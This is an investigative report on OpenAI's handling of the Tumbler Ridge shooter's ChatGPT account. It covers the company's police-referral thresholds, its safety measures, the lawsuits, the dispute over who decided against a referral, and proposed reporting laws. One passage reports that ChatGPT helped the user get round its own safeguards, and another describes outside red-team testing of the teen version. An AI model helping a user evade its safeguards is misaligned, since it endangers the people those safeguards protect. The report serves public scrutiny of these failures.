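Altman took seven weeks to deliver the apology he had promised Eby and Krakowka on 5 March. His letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge is dated 23 April, according to Newton (*OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). Krakowka told a press conference that day that he didn't know when OpenAI would apologise. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published the letter in full on 24 April.

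In the letter, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted police to the account it banned in June. He didn't mention the second account, what ChatGPT had written to the shooter, or who at OpenAI had decided against a referral. He also didn't say whether staff had misapplied the company's rule or the rule itself had been wrong.

In the letter, Altman reaffirmed a commitment to "find ways to prevent tragedies like this in the future" and wrote that OpenAI would keep working with "all levels of government", but he gave no deadline and named no specific measure. This was less definite than the commitment Eby had described in March, when he said Altman had agreed to help the province recommend a national reporting standard. The omission doesn't show that Altman had changed his mind, since a condolence letter is an odd place for policy detail. Eby called the apology "necessary,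 and yet grossly insufficient", according to *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the letter was genuine and declined to add anything.

### The safety post and the seven lawsuits

On 28 April, five days after the date on Altman's letter, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety*, a post about how it handles violent users. The next day, the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The families accused the company and Altman of failing to notify police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, Bond reported.

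In the lawsuit on behalf of Maya Gebala, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be the name of the category the software assigned, which could cover a short story about a shooting as well as a plan for one. If so, the allegation does not contradict O'Leary, who wrote in February that the company had found no credible and imminent planning, because O'Leary was describing what human reviewers concluded afterwards.

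OpenAI responded to the lawsuits by citing its "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence and saying it had strengthened its safeguards, the same points it had made in the post. There is no public evidence of why the company published the post on that date. Given the timing, it may have been preparing for the lawsuits, which it had reason to expect because Gebala's family had already filed a claim in British Columbia in March.

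OpenAI began the post by discussing mass shootings but never mentioned Tumbler Ridge. Harrison Dupré's Futurism article, *Too Little, Too Late*, called it a "balmy blog post" full of "unobjectionable commitments". That criticism of the tone is fair, but the post also contains the fullest public description of how the company reviews violent users.

### How OpenAI described its safeguards in April

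As the first safeguard, OpenAI wrote that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons. For example, a student could ask why a famous shooting happened, but ChatGPT should leave out details that would help someone copy it. If a user is in distress, ChatGPT should suggest local crisis services and encourage the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it should direct them to emergency help.

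OpenAI also listed detection tools beyond the classifiers it usually mentions, including blocklists, hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) and reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering). A reasoning model might be better than a classifier at distinguishing a scene in a thriller from a real threat, but OpenAI gave no error rates for any of these tools.

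When one of them flags an account, trained staff review the conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate for a deeper investigation. OpenAI escalates only a small share of cases, and investigators then assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". In August 2025 the company had described only one small team with the authority to act.

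OpenAI has not published the criteria, so it isn't clear how much they would have helped the dozen or so employees who disagreed about the shooter's account in June 2025.

OpenAI said that outside psychologists, psychiatrists, civil liberties specialists and law enforcement experts advise it on its general approach, and that outside mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary had not included civil liberties specialists in her letter, and they might press the privacy concerns that OpenAI's own lawyers had raised in 2025. But OpenAI did not say that these specialists see individual cases, and it did not mention the Canadian experts whom Altman had agreed to consider including.

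OpenAI also used firmer language about reporting users to police. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat. In April 2026 it wrote that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement". Taken literally, the new wording requires a report once reviewers decide that a case meets the threshold. Reviewers still have to judge whether it does, so the change matters less than it first appears.

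### Which measures were new

Much of the April post repeated the February letter. The table groups the measures by when OpenAI first announced them, including those added later in the year.

| Measure | First announced | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Better handling of warning signs in long conversations | August 2025, as work in progress | April 2026: OpenAI said it had strengthened this, including across separate conversations |
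| Experts help assess difficult cases | February 2026 | Repeated in April and October |
| A user need not state a target, method and date | February 2026 | Repeated in April |
| More local crisis support | February 2026, as a plan | April: described as something ChatGPT does |
| Better detection of banned users who return | February 2026, as a plan | April: no details of any improvement |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | February 2026, as a plan | Absent from the April post |
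| Second-stage investigation with structured criteria | April 2026 | None |
| Trusted contact for adult users | April 2026, as a plan | Launched later |
| Alert to parents when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | July 2026 | October: similar alerts planned for paused accounts |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | October: tighter limits on weapons information |
| Ending violent chats and pausing accounts | October 2026 | None |

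The first row goes back to 2025 because OpenAI acknowledged that year that ChatGPT's safety performance could get worse in long conversations, as Gizmodo reported. In the April post, only the better recognition of warning signs across conversations and the description of the second-stage investigation were both clearly new and relevant to dangerous users. The second-stage investigation may have been new only to the public, since OpenAI did not say when it began.

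### Does a threat still have to be imminent?

OpenAI told Canada in February that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. Yet in April it still described the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", almost the same words it had used to explain why it didn't report the shooter.

In the next sentence of the post, it repeated the February wording about a "potential risk", which is a lower standard.

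O'Leary had also used both phrases in her February letter, where she wrote that experts had helped refine the criteria for when conversations "cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". The old threshold and the looser criteria were therefore both part of the revised protocol, and the old wording in OpenAI's April post was neither a reversal of the February change nor a mistake.

Neither document makes clear how soon an attack must be to count as "imminent". The best clue is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account. The user is not known to have given a date, and the attack was eight months away. If that account qualifies, "imminent" must cover people who might act at any time as well as those who seem likely to act within days. That would be a large change, and users who read only the post's main sentence would be unlikely to notice it. But O'Leary was writing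 with hindsight, so her statement may not show how reviewers would treat a similar user who had not attacked anyone.

The best-documented referral under the revised protocol doesn't help to settle the matter, because the user had a named victim, a method and a date, and would probably have met the 2025 threshold as well. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), the former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida had written that he would wait for his ex-girlfriend in her gym's car park with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. IT之家 reported that an officer who read his messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

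A few anonymised examples of cases OpenAI referred to police, and of cases it didn't, would show what its threshold for referral now means in practice. The company has promised anonymised examples in its first regular safety report but hasn't said whether they will include cases it decided not to refer.

### Safeguards announced after April

OpenAI has since launched the trusted contact feature, which can alert a user's loved ones about mental health concerns, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Scans ChatGPT Conversations and Reports Threats to Law Enforcement*. An adult has to choose the contact in advance. Although someone who is lonely and frightened by their own thoughts might do that, a person secretly planning an attack has an obvious reason not to name a contact.

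OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August while facing a series of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). ChatGPT turns on this set of protections for accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's accompanying guidelines for the model prohibit first-person violent role-play with teenagers, even when it isn't graphic. If this works, ChatGPT would no longer join in when a user like the Texas teenager acts out school shootings, and OpenAI's reviewers would have fewer of these ambiguous stories to judge.

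The best outside test of the teen version, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, found serious problems. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to direct users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. The institute rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk", though it gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests.

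These tests covered harm to oneself, so they don't show how well OpenAI notices threats against other people. But they do show that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This matters for the Tumbler Ridge case because the shooter was reportedly 17 when OpenAI banned the first account. Protections for teenagers would have made no difference unless OpenAI had known or guessed the user's age.

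OpenAI announced its next changes on 30 October. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If this happens several times, the company may temporarily suspend the account, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will limit the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems even when their chats contain no such signs.

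These measures give OpenAI an option between ignoring a user and banning them. A pause might make an angry teenager stop and think, and it gives the user less reason than a permanent ban would to open a second account that OpenAI can't connect to the first. But the software will sometimes cut off a novelist, or a desperate person who was about to ask for help. OpenAI has published no figures on how often this happens.

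None of this gives the police any information, and it may not make reviewers' decisions easier. If ChatGPT ends a violent conversation early, the user has less time to reveal a target or a date, and the company would have to use a shorter log to decide whether to refer the user.

### Referrals, false reports and outside audits

The only public figure for referrals since February 2026 comes from OpenAI, which said it made more than 200 between July and September. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September, so this is roughly one referral for every five million users. In 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and OpenAI made 15 to 30 referrals, or about one per quarter for every 100 to 200 million users. User growth therefore explains very little of the increase.

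The looser criteria are an obvious explanation for the increase, but OpenAI may also have flagged more accounts or hired more people to read them. More users may have made threats, or the two figures may count different things. Without knowing how many accounts staff reviewed, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from the looser criteria.

Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no way for outsiders to check the total. Rijo added that the company didn't separate threats against particular people from broader plots.

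There is no public count of false reports either. OpenAI claims that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, so it must have heard back from police in at least some cases to know this, but it hasn't published those results. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because police may stop an attack without ever being sure it would have happened.

A referral can take an indirect route, as it did in the two cases OpenAI linked to. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. In Florida, the FBI passed the analyst's messages to the sheriff's office about six days before his arrest, according to 虎嗅网. It isn't clear how long the FBI had held them by then. If a threat is imminent, a delay of a few days at any of these stages could matter more than the exact wording of OpenAI's threshold.

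OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will leave out the first months after the February announcement unless the company adds them, and readers won't be able to compare the old protocol with the new one.

No outside audit of OpenAI's police referrals is public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute seemed most likely to produce one, since Solomon had said in April that it had access to OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report. The institute could judge from the protocols whether the rules make sense, but it would also need a sample of real cases, including ones OpenAI didn't refer, to judge whether reviewers follow the rules.

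### British Columbia's claim that reforms did not follow

When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had not taken meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the town, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The site summarized the complaint as alleging that OpenAI had never delivered the safety reforms it promised. The province wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

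In its reply to the lawsuit, quoted by Weichel, OpenAI said it "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials" and to continuing its safety work. It did not name any reform it had completed.

The allegation goes too far if it means that nothing had changed. By September, OpenAI had extended its alerts to parents and launched the teen version. It was also referring far more users to police than it reportedly had in 2025. The province couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't release the figure until five weeks later.

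The allegation is stronger if it concerns the promises made specifically to Canada. OpenAI had agreed to set up direct police contacts, recheck old cases, consider how to involve Canadian experts and give the government a full report on its detection systems. It has not shown publicly that it finished any of these. It may have done some of them privately, since a list of police contacts hardly needs an announcement, but the people of Tumbler Ridge have no way to know. Unlike these promises, a court order would prevent OpenAI from dropping the changes when public attention moved on.

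### Investigations in the United States

On 4 June, 35 Members of Congress (2026) wrote to Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, and to Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind. They asked for a briefing and for written answers by 18 June. Among other things, they asked what policy each company had on notifying police or mental health organisations when users said they planned to harm themselves or others.

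The question was useful, but the members described the Tumbler Ridge case carelessly. They wrongly placed all eight killings at the school and wrote that OpenAI had "declined to share" the flagged messages with police. That wording suggests that OpenAI had refused a police request, when the RCMP did not know about the account until after the attack. The letter did not oblige OpenAI to answer, and no reply appears to be public.

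Several states sent OpenAI a subpoena that month, which is legally binding, as part of an investigation into the safety of its users. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, that the company said it would respond "constructively". He asked a dozen state attorneys general for details and got no response, so it is unclear whether the states are looking at police referrals at all, or mainly at other subjects such as suicide and the handling of users' health data.

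In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over the shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had cooperated with police and that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved in two Florida shootings to seek real-world support.

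The Florida lawsuit concerns OpenAI's statements to its customers, while the criminal investigation looks at what ChatGPT told a suspect. Neither is mainly about whether the company should have called the police, so the state could succeed in both and OpenAI could still decide for itself when to refer users to police.

### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill on 10 June (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media*, 2026). Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). In April, ministers had been undecided about including chatbots, but the bill covers them. The government also released an AI strategy and a privacy bill in the same two weeks (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026).

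Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such a protocol could mean showing the user a helpline, calling the police, or both, depending on the details. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety organisation, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out those details.

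Sharma said the law couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what British Columbia had asked for (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The province's main request in March had been a national duty to report with one minimum threshold for every AI company, so the bill probably didn't include one. In September, after Mother Jones published parts of the shooter's chats, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code as well, to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

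There is a sensible argument for requiring every company to have a crisis protocol, as the federal bill would. Such a rule allows different responses to a suicidal teenager, a stalker and a would-be mass shooter, and it doesn't push companies to report everyone who sounds angry. But if each company writes its own protocol, Canada could end up with much the same arrangement it had in June 2025, when OpenAI had a process and followed it. The bill would improve on that only if the new commission can reject inadequate protocols.

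The US Stored Communications Act lets companies voluntarily give users' data to the authorities in an emergency but sets no safety standard for when they should, as 虎嗅网 explained. The congressional letter asked companies about their policies but didn't propose a rule. As of early December 2026, neither country is known to require AI companies to report users who threaten violence.

### Other AI companies

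OpenAI has published a reporting threshold, though it is vague. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users' conversations to police within six weeks without a published threshold for either. One of the users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

Anthropic appears to have a low threshold for reporting threats against its own people to police. According to *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), an article based on police records by the local news site The San Francisco Focal, the company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats against its staff and offices, including five over threats made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave police the users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted that the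 threats were credible. Under OpenAI's published rule, a threat that reviewers don't find credible shouldn't lead to a police referral.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic was reporting threats against itself. It knew who the possible victims were and where they worked, and anyone who receives a death threat may reasonably call the police without first deciding whether it is serious. These reports don't show what Anthropic would do about a user who fantasised about shooting strangers in a mall, but they do show that an AI company can give police a doubtful threat and let them check it, which is roughly what Eby wanted OpenAI to do. A company would find it hard to justify reporting threats against its own employees more readily than threats against schoolchildren.

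Google's rule for its chatbot, Gemini, is harder to compare. The members of Congress asked Google DeepMind the same question about notifying police that they asked OpenAI, which suggests they hadn't found a clear answer in what either company had published.

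## September to December 2026: the dispute over who made the decision

Altman had apologised in April for OpenAI's failure to alert police, but the company still hadn't said who decided not to alert them. On 2 September, people who were at the school during the shooting alleged in new complaints against OpenAI and Altman that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators.

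Students, teachers and a principal filed the complaints in federal court in San Francisco. Bond counted 30, while Miller (2026) counted 20 in *OpenAI PR team overrode safety concerns before Canada mass shooting, suits allege*. The difference hardly matters for judging the allegation, because one lead attorney, Jay Edelson, represents the victims and their families. The complaints are better read as one account filed many times than as separate evidence of what happened inside OpenAI.

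### What the plaintiffs allege

According to the complaints, the investigations team read the flagged chats in June 2025, concluded that the user posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the RCMP. The plaintiffs say the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation and closed the account instead (Claims Journal, 2026).

The new claim in September was about which leaders made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about referring safety concerns to police. Deidre Rushlow, who taught seventh grade at the school, alleges in her complaint that either Lehane or "someone in his chain of command" made this decision and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs are suing Altman but not Lehane.

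Altman could have approved every referral in 2025, if OpenAI really made only 15 to 30 a year. But OpenAI didn't refer the shooter's case. There must have been many more cases that it didn't refer, and it is unclear whether those went to him as well.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, and that it either ignored the risk of deaths or treated it as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand". Edelson told Bond that Lehane was thinking about the political and public relations consequences if the matter became public.

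This motive is possible, but it wouldn't clearly have led to silence. A referral might have drawn attention to OpenAI staff reading some users' chats, which angered people when the company disclosed it that August, but a shooting by someone OpenAI had banned and not reported would be much worse publicity. A public relations team that believed the threat would have had a good reason to want the police called. The plaintiffs' explanation is more plausible if the executives thought an attack was very unlikely, but then they may also have thought the case fell short of the referral threshold.

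Who made the decision could also affect how much OpenAI has to pay. California generally allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, authorised it or ratified it. If California law applies, the plaintiffs have a financial reason to trace the decision as high up the company as they can. The allegation may still be true, but this incentive is a reason to want evidence for it.

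### What "on information and belief" means

Rushlow's sentence about Lehane and Altman includes the phrase "on information and belief", which American lawyers use for something their client believes but doesn't know first-hand. The phrase is common when the other side holds the evidence. A teacher in Tumbler Ridge could not have watched executives in San Francisco make a decision, so she would have to plead it this way even if it were true.

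Even with that phrase, the plaintiffs are claiming to have some grounds for blaming Lehane's team, because federal courts can penalise lawyers who make factual allegations without a reasonable basis. The lawyers may rely on evidence that they expect to find later, so the plaintiffs may be hoping that OpenAI's own records will prove the claim.

In the passage Bond quoted, the phrase applies to who made the decision and to Altman's approval of it. She reported the investigators' alleged finding and recommendation without the phrase, but quoted only a few words of that part. The plaintiffs might have a document or witness to support the claim about the recommendation, or their lawyers might have based it on The Wall Street Journal's reporting.

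### Kwon's denial

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in an emailed statement the same day that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in "our original referral decision" or that the investigators reported to Lehane "in any way". He also called it "completely untrue" that "political" or "public relations" factors were involved, or that the people making these decisions did not prioritise safety.

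Kwon wrote that the investigators and the legal department report to him. He said they set the standards for referrals and apply them to "really difficult and complex situations", trying to spot warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. He accused one of the lawyers suing OpenAI of making false claims about these teams and about people who had no part in the process. He wrote that the staff know any day at work could bring a decision that stays with them for life.

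Kwon's claim about who reports to whom is probably true, at least of September 2026, because it is easy to check and he would be foolish to lie about it during a lawsuit. But he used the present tense, and the reporting lines might have been different in June 2025. A department can also influence a decision without managing the people who work on it, for instance if someone asks for its opinion on a sensitive case.

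Kwon denied Lehane's own involvement just as firmly, but Rushlow's allegation would also be true if one of Lehane's subordinates had made the decision. Kwon ruled this out only indirectly, by denying that public relations played any part. In the parts of his statement that Bond and Claims Journal quoted, he did not mention Altman's alleged approval or deny that the investigators had recommended a referral. These omissions are weak evidence that the allegations are true, because a press statement can't address every allegation in thirty complaints.

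Kwon's denial covered only the "original" decision, not what Lehane did after the shooting. It would be surprising if the head of public relations and government affairs had not been involved by then.

OpenAI has now publicly said that Lehane did not make the June decision, but it has not said who did. Kwon did not say whether he made it himself. He oversees both teams that handle referrals, so he has a personal stake in how people see the decision, just as Edelson has a stake in winning the case.

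### How the two accounts fit The Wall Street Journal's reporting

The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources support parts of both accounts.

| | The Wall Street Journal's sources | Plaintiffs | Kwon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to call the police? | Some of about a dozen employees | The investigations team | No answer in the quoted statement |
| Who decided against it? | The company's leaders, unnamed | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Not Lehane; the investigators and lawyers apply the standards |
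| Why? | Lawyers generally worried about privacy and needless police visits | To protect OpenAI's image | Not for political or public relations reasons |

The sources say employees urged leaders to act and the leaders refused, which is close to the plaintiffs' account. It fits less well with Kwon's description of specialist teams making hard decisions, unless the "leaders" were the people in charge of those teams. The word could refer to Altman, Kwon, Lehane or a senior lawyer.

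But the sources said that *some* employees wanted a referral, and Vennavally-Rao likewise summarised the newspaper as reporting that "some" safety staff wanted police alerted. The plaintiffs, however, describe a recommendation from the whole investigations team. If the team did agree, a leader who said no was overruling the people OpenAI employed to judge such threats, rather than settling a disagreement among them.

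The newspaper's May article fits Kwon's account better, because its sources said the legal team resisted more referrals. However, they were describing the summer meeting, not the June decision.

The reasons are also harder to separate than either side suggests. Suppose someone at OpenAI argued in June that users would be upset to learn the company was sending their chats to police. That argument could reflect concern for both users' privacy and the company's image, and a judge or jury might find both concerns even in a full record of the discussion.

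The most important allegation, that OpenAI overruled its own experts, doesn't depend on Lehane's role. It would be true if the investigators recommended a referral and a senior lawyer or Kwon rejected it, even though the plaintiffs would then be wrong about the public relations team.

### Marple's criticism

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that there was still no meaningful system of independent authority over AI companies, despite warnings from many experts, and that the only people checking safety systems were "the same people who make money from it".

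Marple worked on the investigations team in 2024, so his remarks are not first-hand evidence about the June 2025 decision. His criticism applies whether Lehane or Kwon made the final decision, since both are executives of the company that sells ChatGPT. It would still apply, though less strongly, if the investigators had decided alone.

The profit motive doesn't explain every decision not to call the police. An independent official applying the same threshold to the same chats might also have decided that no attack was imminent. But a regulator with the right powers could have demanded OpenAI's file on the case soon after the shooting. Instead, the public has had to piece together how OpenAI made the decision from anonymous sources, press statements and lawsuits.

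### British Columbia's version

British Columbia had announced in July that it planned to sue, and on 21 September it filed its own lawsuit in the same San Francisco court. Weichel reported that the province alleges OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the RCMP and the company's leadership refused. In the passages he quoted, the province blamed "management's decision not to notify the RCMP" without naming Lehane. This claim is more cautious than the one in the September complaints and could be true even if everything Kwon said about Lehane is correct.

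It isn't independent confirmation, though. The province's lawyers are in close contact with the Vancouver firm that represents the victims, and the two groups may be relying on the same information. No court has tested either version.

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, told reporters that the conversation was "so alarming that it triggered an internal review". OpenAI's staff routinely review flagged accounts, so the review itself is weak evidence that the chats were unusual. The employees' argument about whether to call the police is much better evidence.

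Sharma said the province was suing in the United States because OpenAI had made its decision there. Officials said any money the province won would go to the town and would help pay for a school to replace the one where the shooting took place.

Sharma also said the government had asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat history and that the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she added. OpenAI did not explain the refusal in its short reply to the lawsuit.

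OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to refuse. Even police normally need a warrant or its equivalent to get the contents of conversations from OpenAI, and a provincial government preparing a lawsuit has a weaker claim to them. Few companies would volunteer evidence to someone about to sue them. But the refusal meant that the province had to respond to a mass shooting of its residents without seeing what OpenAI's reviewers had seen.

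The province eventually got the chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes the complete logs as an exhibit to the British Columbia plaintiffs' complaint.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press report. If the documents include internal records, they could reveal more about the June decision than the chats can.

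### The order against blanket sealing

The plaintiffs quoted the shooter's chats in their amended complaints and in their arguments for keeping the cases in California. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to seal this material from the public. US court filings are normally public, and Corley ruled on 3 December that the defendants had not shown specific, compelling reasons to make an exception, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

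OpenAI argued that releasing the chats could affect the RCMP's ongoing investigation. Corley replied that neither the RCMP nor any other government body in British Columbia had asked her to seal anything, and that the province opposed sealing. Her answer is convincing because the police are much better placed than OpenAI to know what would harm their investigation.

The company also cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that the request had been pending for more than a month without any person or organisation in the province claiming a privacy interest.

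OpenAI's remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when companies can disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT, or that the company could not consent to the disclosure. The second point probably comes from a provision that lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its release. An email provider carries messages to other people, but a ChatGPT user is arguably writing to OpenAI's own product, which could make OpenAI the recipient.

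Corley decided only that OpenAI hadn't proved its case here, and left open whether the law can ever cover chatbots. The question has little bearing on June 2025, because the law has an exception for emergencies and OpenAI has never publicly said that the law stopped it from calling the RCMP.

She considered a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published so much of the material. That autumn, Mother Jones had run two articles based on the chats and found that ChatGPT had helped the user get round its safeguards.

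### What stays hidden

At the plaintiffs' request, Corley allowed redactions of specific instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and of references to other people, whom the plaintiffs described as living. She found only one such name in the British Columbia complaint. These redactions protect private individuals and the public much more than they protect OpenAI.

She also turned down the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified as a minor with mental health problems.

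That description could also matter for the June decision. If the user mentioned being a minor on the first account, OpenAI's reviewers might have known the user was a teenager. This would fit the company's later explanation that it had worried about the distress a police visit can cause a young person. But the user might have mentioned it only on the second account, months after the reviewers decided.

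Corley set 8 December for the release, but reports differ on what would be released. The Canadian Press reported that the chats would become public except for those about weapons and explosives, and that the parties had 14 days to meet about how to seal those. Bot Mutiny reported that only the amended complaints and briefs were due that day. It said the complete logs would stay sealed for the time being, and that the parties had 7 days to discuss them and 14 to file a combined request for sealing.

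Bot Mutiny's version is more detailed and links to the order, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, the 8 December filings contain extracts that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose. Readers could compare these with the extracts Mother Jones published, but couldn't yet check either selection against the whole record.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had also asked to join the case to unseal the records. Corley denied that request as moot because her ruling had left nothing more to decide on it.

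### Will the released documents show who decided?

The unsealing probably did not reveal who made the decision. OpenAI had wanted to hide the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which did not include the staff's discussion about calling the police. The allegations about Lehane and Altman had been public since September.

A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss the cases also became public on 7 December. Bot Mutiny described it as a new motion, but IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reported that the company had filed it weeks earlier. Both summaries of the motion cover OpenAI's legal duties and ChatGPT's behaviour but don't mention any explanation of who decided against a referral. No news report up to 8 December described an internal record of the decision.

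The evidence most likely to settle the dispute is OpenAI's case notes and staff messages from June 2025, and what the people who took part remember. If the lawsuits go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the records and question Kwon, Lehane and the investigators under oath. So far, the public has only an emailed statement from Kwon and allegations drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Even then, some of the most useful messages might stay secret. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company's employees and its lawyers about legal advice, and according to Kwon, the legal department is one of the two teams that handle referrals. OpenAI could try to withhold messages in which its lawyers advised against calling the RCMP. Messages from the global affairs team would be harder to withhold, because public relations advice doesn't usually get the same protection. The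 plaintiffs may therefore get the relevant records more easily if they are right about Lehane's team than if the lawyers made the decision.

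## Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, and whether a warning would have helped

The plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI had a legal obligation to act on what its staff had read, regardless of who rejected a referral in June 2025. If it had none, even a bad decision about the shooter's account might not entitle them to damages. They also have to show that a report to police would probably have prevented the shooting, and much of the evidence on that comes from outside the company.

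### Why people usually don't have to report danger

In most of the United States and Canada, someone who learns that another person plans to kill has no general duty to tell the police or the victim. Courts distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable for the injuries, but a stranger who sees the car coming and says nothing usually isn't, even if a shout would have prevented the accident.

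This rule can protect people who behave appallingly, but a general duty to warn would be hard to apply. Dozens of people may hear the same alarming remark, and a court would struggle to decide which of them should have reported it and how sure they had to be. Legislatures have made exceptions for particular dangers, for example by requiring teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse.

Courts make an exception for a "special relationship", a connection with the dangerous person or with the victim that makes it fair to expect protection. A prison has such a relationship with its inmates because it controls them, and a school has one with its pupils because they depend on it for safety. The victims in Tumbler Ridge did not depend on OpenAI in that way, so the plaintiffs would naturally argue that the company's relationship with the shooter created a duty.

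### The Tarasoff case

The best-known special relationship of this kind is between a psychotherapist and a patient. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers held Poddar briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

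Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, they might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The court found that the campus police had no such duty, because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

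California later limited the rule to threats against an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender had said that if he were released he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county let him go home, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the county hadn't needed to warn the police, the offender's mother or local parents, because he hadn't threatened anyone in particular. In 1985, California's legislature similarly limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, meaning someone the therapist could identify even if the patient didn't give a name.

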